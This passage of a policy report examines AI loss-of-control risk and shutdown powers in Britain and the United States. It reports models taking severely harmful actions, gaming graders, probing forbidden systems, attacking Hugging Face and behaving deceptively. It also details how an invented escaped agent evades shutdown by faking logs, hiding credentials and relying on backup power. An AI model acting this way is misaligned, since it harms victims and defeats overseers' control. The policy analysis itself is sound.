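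Newer models also behave somewhat better. In a simulated version of the exercise that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was about 30%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still high. Both newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

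### How likely is a catastrophic loss of control?

The best argument against alarm is that today's systems can't do enough damage, even when they misbehave. Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had given them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, in an outside assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

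They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic itself listed reasons for doubt, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, or that their abilities might change suddenly as they grew larger.

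The METR team worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, a reviewer who agrees with a company's conclusion but rejects much of its reasoning is more informative than one who endorses both. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion will need revising as models become more capable.

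A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), was based on much wider access and examined the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Models that speed up AI research could shorten the time before more capable ones arrive, leaving less time to improve the safeguards that METR had found inadequate.

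Some prominent researchers expect much worse. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

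Christiano and METR don't necessarily contradict each other. METR judged models that existed in July 2026, while Christiano was forecasting the next three years, when a model could become capable enough to do what July's agents couldn't. They differ mainly over how soon limited capability will stop being a protection.

Forecasts like these address superintelligence more directly than the tests and incidents do, but they are harder to check. There has never been an AI takeover to compare predictions against, and people may mean quite different probabilities by "a high risk". Christiano's explanation is more useful than that phrase because part of it can be tested now. OpenAI's agents went to extraordinary lengths to game a grader, and the company found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. These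 findings don't show that a model trained this way would go on to seize power. Gaming the grader would first have to develop into a lasting effort to avoid human control, and the system would have to be able to sustain that effort. The agents of July 2026 showed little sign of either.

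## Would cutting off computing stop an escaped system?

Cutting off computing would stop an escaped AI system if officials could find every machine it was using and shut them all down before it started up somewhere else. How hard that would be depends mostly on how far the system had spread. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do".

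Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. Events in the summer of 2026 support that view, since AISI and OpenAI both shut down their own agents. A state power to cut off computing would matter more if a company could not stop its system, or refused to.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University studied that kind of case in the most detail. They set out six escalating responses, the last of which is cutting off the electricity supply. They concluded that if American officials decided tomorrow to cut off an escaped system's electricity, they could not do so both quickly and lawfully.

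| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and cancelling of credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts or access tokens that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers outside the developer's control |
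| 4. Shutting down the site | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compulsory network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | Many companies have to act, and missing one connection could be enough to spoil the attempt |
| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using computers abroad |

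Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents have already caused problems on the first two rungs.

Officials would need to cut off computing only if other measures failed. Those measures could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because someone or something has compromised its systems, or because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If each of these four problems had an independent one in five chance of occurring, all four would occur together in about one in 600 emergencies. But Colgan and colleagues argue that the problems would not be independent, because a capable system could cause several of them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, or by feeding them false monitoring data.

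This is a good reason not to take comfort from multiplying small probabilities. But it applies more to a very capable system than to the moderately capable one that Colgan and colleagues mostly have in mind. A system that could deceive its developer, its host and several network companies at once would probably not be running in a single known building.

### A mid-sized firm's agent

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments from them under the label of consulting fees, and adapts faster than their defenders can respond.

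The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies it with false logs. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't work because it has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't help because its licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines running it.

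The data centre operator is in a much better position because it can switch off the rented machines without understanding the agent. But the operator has a paying customer whose records look normal, so it may well want a court order before acting. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown when companies won't act voluntarily. If the operator still did not act, officials could turn to the network companies, but every company that connects the site to the internet would have to cut it off.

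Neither of the leading legislative proposals fits this case well. Lieu's bill would probably let the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders to the developer, which can't stop the agent, but not to the mid-sized firm that can, because the firm earns too little for the bill to cover. If the same thing happened in Britain, Sobel's amendment would let a minister close the data centre only if the firm had made its agent available to many people or to essential services. Clement-Jones's version would be more useful because it covers any AI system operating from a data centre.

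Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Sobel's amendment handles this better than most, because the equipment and exercises it requires could save hours in a case like this one.

The invented case is also fairly easy, because the agent stays on identifiable machines inside the United States. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting off computing is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They write that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. That claim goes further than the evidence from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents moved their tools onto other companies' machines but apparently never moved the model itself. Small models are easier to move but generally less capable.

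### Why cutting the electricity may not be enough

Data centres have batteries and generators so that they can keep working when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues list this on-site backup among five reasons a power shutdown could fail, along with the difficulty of locating the agent and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running.

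Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, has had several episodes of this kind. On 22 July 2026, data centres there suddenly stopped drawing 3.8 gigawatts from the grid (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* apparently describes the same event, but puts the figure at 3.1 gigawatts and says the sites switched to backup power within about 30 seconds of a power line going down.

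Backup power could also keep a rogue agent running for several days after the grid supply is cut, which is enough time for it to do a lot. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that data centres relied on backup power for several days after a fire at a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025.

The American government already takes data centres off the grid, but it assumes they will keep running. During the heatwaves of 2026, the Energy Department repeatedly let grid operators push data centres onto their own generators to prevent blackouts. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorisations for PJM alone between May and July. The same method would do little to stop an escaped system, because the computers it ran on would still have power.

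Some new sites will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one research firm was tracking 12 projects that planned to use on-site power as their main supply, with a total announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. When a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, it ran on diesel generators. Officials could eventually stop such a site by cutting off both its gas and its diesel deliveries, but that would take longer than opening a circuit breaker.

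Backup power is a problem mainly when the operator can't or won't cooperate. A cooperative operator can switch off the servers directly, so officials would have no reason to involve the electricity company. An operator that is hostile, or has lost control of its building's systems, is unlikely to turn off the generators, so officials would probably have to send people into the building. The regulations under Sobel's amendment could make this easier by requiring shutdown equipment that cuts backup power as well as the mains.

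### Matching the order to the incident

Most emergencies would call for something narrower than closing a site. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown describe levels of intervention, from the hardware up to the software and networks through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical ability to carry out an order there. They may not be the AI model's developers or owners.

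An official would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure or combination of measures would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check afterwards that it worked. In July, OpenAI could not have told an official where the Hugging Face attack was coming from until the attack was over.

To stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, it might be enough to block a network address, restrict access to the model's programming interface or disconnect particular chips. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an escaped agent could require several broader measures at once, and more coordination among the people carrying them out. In the Brown case, for instance, switching off the firm's rented machines would stop the agent from making new decisions, but the victims would still have to find and cancel the credentials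 it had created.

Ordinary commercial software can also keep running after a shutdown, without any intention to resist. Banks and cloud companies design their services to survive the loss of a building, so if one site fails, the service sends its traffic to another region or restarts there automatically. Queued tasks may continue too. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* makes this point about Sobel's amendment, but accepts that emergency powers could work against a system concentrated in Britain. It recommends that companies keep records of where their AI systems run and what those systems can reach, so that staff can suspend access, freeze queues and isolate one system at a time. An emergency order would be much more effective at a company that had done this.

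Another approach is to build the switch into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that each data centre chip could need a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and stop working if it didn't arrive. The authorities could then stop a chip without sending anyone to the building. They would still need to know which chips to stop, unless they were willing to stop them all. Chips already in use without the feature would keep running, so the method would take years to become effective.

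Better kill switches won't help if nobody is willing to use them. Vermeer says that incentives discourage a company from using one even where it is trivial to build, because a shutdown costs the company money and lets competitors get ahead. This is one of the better arguments for giving someone outside the company the authority to order a shutdown. That authority would address a company's unwillingness to act, but it wouldn't help an official who can't find the system.

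### Small sites, open weights and foreign computers

Finding the system is harder because so many small sites could run it. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, so a site could run dozens of these servers and stay below the one-megawatt threshold at which the British government plans to start regulating most data centres. Officials might have no record of such a site and no secure line to its manager.

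Developers of open-weight models can't switch off copies that other people run. Each copy still has an operator and runs on a machine, so an infrastructure order can stop a copy in a known building, but it can't stop the model as a whole. Forkast, a news site, reports that the sponsors of Lieu's bill are open to amending it later to cover such models. An amendment could impose duties on developers before they publish a model, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

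An infrastructure order cannot reach computers abroad unless the other country agrees to help. A developer order can have effects across borders, because an American company told to stop its model can usually also stop it on the foreign servers it rents. This gives the United States an advantage over Britain, where ministers would mostly be giving orders to the local branches and landlords of foreign companies.

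Because of these limits, a shutdown power could help in only some emergencies. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A shutdown power is useful only in the costly cases. For the impossible ones, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, by sharply reducing what an AI system could attack. Nobody can be sure in advance which kind an emergency will be, so a government that wanted to be prepared would need to fund both a shutdown power and resilience.

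### "Cannot simply turn AI off"

The British government cites foreign computing as a reason to reject a kill switch. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", and a spokesperson later told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", as quoted by Slashdot.

This is right about a system that runs abroad. If an agent in an American data centre attacked British hospitals, closing British data centres would not stop it and might make things worse for the hospitals. Most leading models come from American companies, so this could easily be the more common case.

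But the spokesperson was talking about blocking access to models, while the amendments are mainly about shutting down systems and the data centres that run them. If a dangerous agent were running on British computers, shutting it down could end its attack, even if other countries had dangerous agents too. The government has shown that the power would be useless in many emergencies, but not in all of them.

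Supporters such as Clement-Jones can reply that protecting British infrastructure is worthwhile even if the danger continues elsewhere. The reply is convincing when the attack comes from a British data centre. When it comes from abroad, disconnecting the system's victims or blocking its traffic would be more useful. The government's own vendor-related directions would help only if an essential service was using the dangerous product, not if the product was breaking into the service.

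An order might also be worth giving even if it only slowed a system down. An agent that lost half its computing could do less, and defenders would have more time to repair their systems. How much this helps depends on whether anyone uses the extra time. OpenAI did not use it when it interrupted its agents for two days in July.

The remaining reply is that Britain should act jointly with other countries, and the government partly agrees. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Sobel intends his separate bill against superintelligence as a first step towards international rules. Ministers refused to support it, but Burnham has since called for an international agreement of his own. The fact that a national power stops at the border is a reason to negotiate with other countries, but not much of a reason to go without the power at home, since a country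 that joined a coordinated shutdown would need some legal means of carrying out its part.

### Stopping a system that has spread worldwide

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer explored three technical options against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The first was to set off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, which would damage electronics over very large areas. The second was to shut down the global internet. The third was to use specialised AI tools against the rogue system, including "hunter/killer" agents that would track it down and disrupt it.

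None of these options resembles the switch that supporters describe to the public. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to work would come from a nuclear explosion, and it would destroy hospitals' and power companies' equipment along with the AI's. An internet shutdown would need a huge number of networks in rival countries to cooperate. It would also leave isolated computers running and make it much harder for governments to coordinate. Specialised AI tools would do the least damage if they worked, but they would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue system and reliable enough not to go rogue themselves.

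Some people want to install a global switch before it is needed. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI to cause human extinction on its present course, has called for an "off switch". The paper itself proposes mechanical circuit breakers, with no internet connection, that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the whole internet. These breakers would be hard to hack, and no government would have to decide when to use them. But they would still need a signal that there was an emergency, and a false alarm would cut everyone off.

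Proposals for a coordinated halt rely instead on agreements between governments. Yudkowsky's 2023 article called for multinational agreements to prevent developers from moving banned training runs to another country. Inspectors could detect such runs relatively easily, because a site that can train a leading model is large, expensive and difficult to hide. They would find it much harder to verify that a country had stopped running copies of an existing model at many small sites. A treaty could therefore do more to prevent a dangerous system from being developed than to stop one that had already spread.

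A treaty would also have to settle who could declare an emergency and how each country would know that the others had complied. Those are hard questions because a country that secretly kept its systems running could gain an advantage over its rivals.

Burnham wants a more modest agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, countries would commit to keeping AI under human control, telling the public about its risks, letting independent experts check developers' work, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. The proposal does not include a duty to halt anything. Common standards for reporting incidents could still make a shutdown more effective, since a government can't ask another country to switch off a system that neither knows about.

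### Which order would work in which case

The agents in the known incidents of 2026 depended on models that their developers could still stop, so a developer order would have been enough once someone understood what was happening. An infrastructure order would add most where a customer runs a licensed model in a known data centre, as in the Brown case. Either kind of order would achieve much less against open-weight models and copies abroad.

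| Where the system is running | Would a developer order work? | Would an infrastructure order work? |
|---|---|---|
| On computers its developer owns or rents | Yes, if the developer can find every running copy | Yes, at known sites within the country, but officials would rarely need it unless the developer refused or had lost control |
| On a customer's computers, under licence | Only if the developer has kept some technical control | Yes, if officials can find the site, its operator can cut the backup power too, and there are no copies elsewhere |
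| On other people's computers, as an open-weight model | No | Only for copies at known sites within the country |
| On computers abroad, as a copy outside the developer's control | No | Only with the other country's help |

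## Could existing powers or milder measures do the job?

British ministers could probably close a data centre in an emergency under laws they already have. American officials have no clear power to do the same, although in June 2026 they used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models within hours. Companies can also handle many incidents with milder measures if they notice the incidents in time.

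### What British ministers can already do

The broadest British power is in the *Civil Contingencies Act* (2004). It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and disruption to energy, money, communications, transport or health services. An AI agent's attack on hospitals or the electricity grid could count, even if the agent was running abroad.

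Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. They can prohibit an activity, let officials confiscate or destroy property, and give a minister the power to issue orders, including spoken ones. A minister could therefore order an operator to shut down a data centre, and authorise people to enter and shut it down if the operator refused.

Under the 2004 Act, an emergency only has to be "about to occur", whereas Sobel's amendment, NC12, which was written with AI in mind, requires a compromise that has already happened. If ministers learned that a model was about to attack the grid, they might therefore be able to act under the 2004 Act but not under NC12.

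The Act also has stronger checks. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that the regulations' effect is proportionate to the emergency. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. These checks shouldn't delay the first order much, because a senior minister can make the regulations alone if waiting for the usual royal order might cause serious damage.

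A bigger drawback is that nobody has practice using the power. In the Act's first twenty years, no government made emergency regulations under it, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials would have to draft the regulations during the emergency, specify which regions they covered and provide for a coordinator in each. The penalties for disobeying are also light for a large company, with a maximum prison term of three months, compared with two years under Clement-Jones's clause.

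Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 is narrower but simpler. It lets the Secretary of State require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service. The minister must reasonably believe this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security, but doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely. A company that ignores the suspension or restriction commits an offence.

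This power could cut a data centre's connection to the outside world, but the servers would keep running. Cutting off a site with several internet carriers would take an order against each one. Parliament wrote the section for telecoms companies. It also covers "associated facilities", but it is doubtful whether that includes a building that rents out servers.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a third power even without the last-resort clauses. Ministers could give directions to regulated companies, including operators of larger data centres, when a cyber threat endangered national security. When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, it said ministers might, for example, require companies to increase monitoring or isolate high-risk systems. Isolating the machines that a rogue agent was using would achieve much of what supporters of a kill switch want.

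It is less clear whether the direction would apply if the agent belonged to a customer. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill's requirements for data centres focus on the operator's own networks and systems. An agent could attack hospitals from rented servers without harming the operator's systems, and the operator could argue that the threat was outside the scheme. Ministers could remove this doubt with a short amendment.

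### American emergency laws and their gaps

American law contains several emergency powers that people suggest using against an AI system. Congress designed none of them for that purpose.

| Power | What it allows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 | The President can close or take over facilities for wire communication | The President must first proclaim a war or the threat of one, and a data centre may not count as such a facility |
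| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | The Energy Secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or connect electricity in an emergency | Its purpose is to keep electricity flowing |
| Section 215A of the same Act | The Energy Secretary can order measures to protect the grid after the President identifies a grid security emergency | The grid itself must be in danger |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | A substantial part of the threat must come from abroad |
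| Defense Production Act | The President can put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Its purpose is to get things made, so an order to stop a computer would be a stretch |
| Court injunction | A judge can order a company to stop, without hearing its side first if the harm is immediate | The government needs a legal claim, evidence and somebody to name in the order |

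Section 215A comes closest on paper to allowing a quick power cut, because it lets the Energy Secretary act without notice or a hearing. But it wouldn't help against an agent that emptied bank accounts but didn't attack the grid. Section 706 gives the President wider powers over radio, which require only a proclaimed national emergency, but they wouldn't help with servers connected by cable.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains why Colgan and colleagues found no quick and lawful way to cut an escaped system's power. The people who wrote the grid's rules never planned for an industrial site that had to be disconnected urgently, or for software in one building harming people thousands of miles away.

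The remaining option is the courts. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, and prosecutors would have a reasonable claim against a firm whose agent was breaking into hospitals. But Heatmap News reports that the whole process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Much of that time would probably go on working out what was happening and finding evidence to persuade a judge. A new power for an official would save more time on finding evidence than on working out what was happening, since the official would also need grounds to act.

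The legal gap matters most in emergencies of moderate size. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. But in their example of a mid-sized firm's AI agent extorting money from a few hundred organisations, officials would be much more likely to wait for a lawyer.

### Export controls as a kill switch

The American government has already made a company switch off leading models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. According to Greenberg Traurig's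 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government was worried about people misusing Fable 5 after somebody found a way around its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

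The dispute ended fairly quickly. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Fortune reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, 2026). According to the German broadcaster DW, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

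A determined government can therefore use existing law to stop a model that an American company hosts, though the order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a detailed case against it. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who uses a chatbot never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Its letter to Anthropic also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners.

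Officials would have had even more trouble with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A customer sued over the export order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

An export order is also poorly suited to dealing with a loss of control. The June order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. If an agent that had escaped its operator had no foreign users, blocking foreigners would achieve nothing. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

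The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about a new power. The government got what it wanted in an evening without one, but it had to pretend the problem was nationality, and American customers lost the models as a result. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

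### Milder measures

Even the June order left Anthropic's other models available, including Claude Opus 4.8, so many customers could switch. Withdrawing one model is much less disruptive than closing a building, and slowing a model, cancelling an agent's credentials or isolating part of a network is milder still. An operator can usually reverse these steps within minutes if they prove mistaken, so staff have less reason to hesitate.

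Developers can also automate shutdowns. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident and is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown could take effect long before anyone had briefed a minister. But it would only help if the company had turned it on, and in July OpenAI had useful monitors but wasn't running them on the tests that went wrong. A legal duty to monitor internal tests would address that failure more directly than a shutdown power.

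Testing before release aims to catch a dangerous model earlier. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which the federal government can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 Sol to administration-approved customers at the administration's request. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them ran on the research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and checks on release do nothing about a model that is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

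Incident reporting could help with internal models if the rules cover near misses. Gowling WLG explains that under the British bill, data centre operators would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and give fuller details within 72 hours. This would include some incidents that could have had a significant impact but didn't. In the United States, an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a proposal that would require reports within seven days. The department receiving them would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. All these deadlines are shorter than the 15 days in Lieu's kill switch bill.

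OpenAI could not have reported an attack it didn't know about, whatever the deadline. But its staff had noticed warning signs in May and June. If the law had required OpenAI to report those signs, somebody outside the company might have asked why the tests were still running.

Outside assessors could ask such questions without waiting for a report. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. The assessors have no power to stop anything, and both arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The assessors would be useful to a government mainly because they could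 provide information that doesn't come from the companies' managers.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that companies will restrain themselves is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

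This is hard to reconcile with Sobel's picture of companies recklessly racing ahead. OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market, though no law required it to. It also responded to the kind of behaviour that matters for loss of control before the model had harmed anyone outside the company.

But OpenAI may have lost fairly little by holding the model back, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also chose the standard that the model failed, and could choose a lower one next time. It made the decision two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, while Congress was considering a kill switch bill, so the threat of regulation may have influenced it. And holding back a new model is easier than withdrawing one that millions of customers already use. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to withdraw such a model in June when officials asked.

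Anthropic may have been right to refuse, if the flaw was as minor as it said. But under a voluntary system, the company decides whether the flaw is minor, and it has a lot of money at stake.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is different from shutting it down. The decision kept the model from the public but doesn't by itself prevent staff from running it inside the company, where the July agents started.

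### Resilience instead of a switch

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for putting most of the effort into making society harder to damage. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

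A large advantage of resilience over a shutdown power is that it doesn't depend on finding the AI system. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected against a rogue agent in another country, an open-weight model on a private server or an ordinary criminal. Resilience also doesn't require giving ministers new powers over companies.

The benefits would start now, because the attacks are already happening. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which processes blood tests for the National Health Service. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told MPs in a debate published by Parallel Parliament that the attack delayed 11,000 appointments. He also said that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference probably reflects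 which organisations choose to get certified. In the same debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said that only about 33,000 certificates were issued in 2024, which supports the claim of neglect.

Resilience leaves the attacking AI running. An agent that fails against one hospital can try another, and a very capable one might find weaknesses faster than defenders could fix them. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that institutions will have time to adapt, but that won't convince people who expect superintelligence within a few years. Resilience is also slow to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

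That warning is also a reason to want resilience alongside a shutdown power. If an electricity company can't operate without a particular model, officials will hesitate to switch the model off even when it is dangerous. They could order a shutdown much more easily if the company had a working fallback.

### What a new power would add

Supporters reply that general emergency law gives officials authority but not the equipment, contacts or practice to use it, and this is true of the British law. Ministers can make emergency regulations under the 2004 Act only once an emergency has happened or is about to, and the regulations lapse within 30 days. So ministers can't use them to make a data centre install a switch that cuts its backup power, keep a secure line to the government or practise a shutdown every year.

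This is a good argument for the duties in NC12, but a weaker one for the minister's power to order a shutdown. Parliament could require the equipment and exercises without giving the minister that power. The government might not need a new clause for some of this, since the bill already requires data centres to take appropriate security measures, and a code of practice will set out which measures are appropriate.

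In Britain, the power itself would still let a minister act without drafting regulations first, and companies would face heavier penalties for refusing. Clement-Jones's version would also make it clear that ministers can give orders to AI companies directly. But the power would be subject to weaker parliamentary checks, and the 2004 Act already largely covers the emergencies it is meant for. The case for the duties is much stronger than the case for the power.

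The American gap is more serious because officials lack clear authority as well as preparation. No federal law clearly lets an official order a company to stop a model that is causing harm within the United States. Export controls worked in June because Anthropic immediately obeyed a doubtful order, a letter about foreign nationals. Another company might go to court instead. Lieu's bill would give the largest companies a clear duty to obey, list the incidents that justify an order, and require the order to be proportionate. Even for the companies, that would be better than the June letter.

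Lieu's bill would not close the gap that Colgan and colleagues describe, because it wouldn't cover the mid-sized firm or the data centre that rents it servers. Congress could cover both by creating a specific legal claim for the government to bring against anyone hosting an out-of-control AI system, with a judge available at any hour to hear it. This would be slower than an order from an official. But the data centre in their example would probably want a court order anyway before cutting off a paying customer, so a fast one might be enough.

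## What would a shutdown cost, and how likely must the danger be to outweigh it?

A shutdown could cost very little or several billion dollars, depending mostly on whether it stopped one AI model, one data centre or a whole cloud provider. No government seems to have closed a data centre to stop an AI system, so the best evidence on cost comes from accidental outages. Weighing that cost against the danger is harder, because nobody knows how likely the danger is.

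### What recent outages cost

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike issued a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The failure grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets over several days (Gorelick, 2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta was still recovering a week later, according to AccuWeather's *We finally know what caused the global tech outage*.

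Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Its estimate includes $1.94 billion for health care companies, $1.15 billion for banks and $0.86 billion for airlines, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B* (2024).

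Other estimates are very different. TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* reports that Parametrix's chief executive put the worldwide loss at about $15 billion, while Tech Economy reported a $1 billion estimate from the American research firm Anderson Economic Group. Part of the gap probably comes from what each firm counted and how early it published. Still, the cost of even a well-studied outage is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

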